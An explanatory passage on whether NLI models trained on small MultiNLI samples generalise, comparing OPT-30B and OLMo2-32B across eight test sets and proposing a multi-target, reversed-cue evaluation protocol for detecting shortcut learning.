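Boglioni and colleagues examined whether a model that does well on one unfamiliar dataset also does well on others. They trained language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on small samples of MultiNLI or SNLI and tested them on seven other datasets. The table gives the scores of the largest model in each family after training on 128 MultiNLI examples, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 50% throughout.

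| Tested on | OPT-30B (%) | OLMo2-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| SNLI | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| SciTail | 74.7 | 53.7 |
| RTE | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| HANS | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 50.7 | 68.2 |
| PAWS | 48.6 | 66.9 |

The models are about equally good on MultiNLI, but OPT is 21 points ahead on SciTail and 15 points behind on ANLI. Either model could have looked like the better generaliser in a study that used only one of these test sets. Some scores varied a good deal between runs, but the differences on ANLI and PAWS are much larger than that variation.

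The study's main analysis follows each model during training. A model that improves on MultiNLI will often improve on several other datasets at once, which would make their scores rise together for an uninteresting reason. Boglioni and colleagues therefore predict the score on each dataset from the MultiNLI or SNLI score at the same moment and keep only the difference:

residual = actual score − predicted score

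If a model's MultiNLI score predicts 60% on HANS and 55% on ANLI, but it gets 64% and 58%, the residuals are +4 and +3 points. The researchers found that residuals tended to rise and fall together for some pairs of datasets and to move in opposite directions for others. The same pair could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the researchers found no consistent pattern by model size or training dataset.

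Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. OPT did little better than guessing on WNLI and PAWS, so its small changes in score may mean nothing. Very small training samples also make models unstable, and the results might be more regular with full training. The table is still good evidence that one test set is not enough, because the two models differ by large amounts in opposite directions.

Boglioni and colleagues did not measure which shortcuts work on each test set. Models' scores on two datasets that both penalise word overlap might agree more often than their scores on two that penalise different cues. Grouping the test sets by the cues they penalise could reveal a pattern in these results.

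### A better test

A test of whether a model has learned the task should combine several targets with measurements of the shortcut on each of them:

1. **Find the cues in the source.** Count the ones that researchers already suspect, including those that involve both sentences, and use partial-input classifiers to look for others.
2. **Choose several targets built in different ways.** For each target, measure whether each cue is predictive, neutral or misleading. Report an AUC for every label, with its uncertainty.
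3. **Add a reversed-cue set.** In this set the cue always points to the wrong label. Match it with similar examples that have the same labels but where the cue is right.
4. **Score the full model on each part separately.** An average over targets can hide a failure on one of them.
5. **Check for other causes of failure.** Have people answer the same examples, relabel a sample by the source's definitions, and train a comparison model on the target's own data.

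The pattern of scores is then more informative than any single score. In the table below, "high" and "low" are relative to the scores of people and the comparison model.

| Cue predictive | Cue neutral | Cue reversed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | lowest | the model depends on this cue |
| high | high | high | the model does not need this cue |
| low | low | low | the topic or the labels differ, or the model has learned little |
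| high | high on one target, low on another | high | something specific to the second target |

The second row is the best outcome for a model, but it covers only the cues that someone measured. For example, a model can pass a reversed-negation test and still fail HANS.

The reversed-cue set doesn't need to be large. With 400 examples where the cue is right and 400 where it is wrong, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is at most 3.5 points, so a gap of 10 points would be easy to distinguish from noise. Developers should keep such a set out of training, because it can quickly stop being a useful test, as it did when BERT scored perfectly after training on the HANS templates.

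Most of the materials for such a test already exist for models trained on SNLI. SNLI's hypothesis cues also predict labels in MultiNLI and SICK but have almost no predictive value in JOCI. Srikanth and Rudinger's 300 rewritten examples, minus those the hypothesis-only classifier originally got wrong, can serve as the reversed set. HANS would add a test of word overlap, which none of the other sets isolates.
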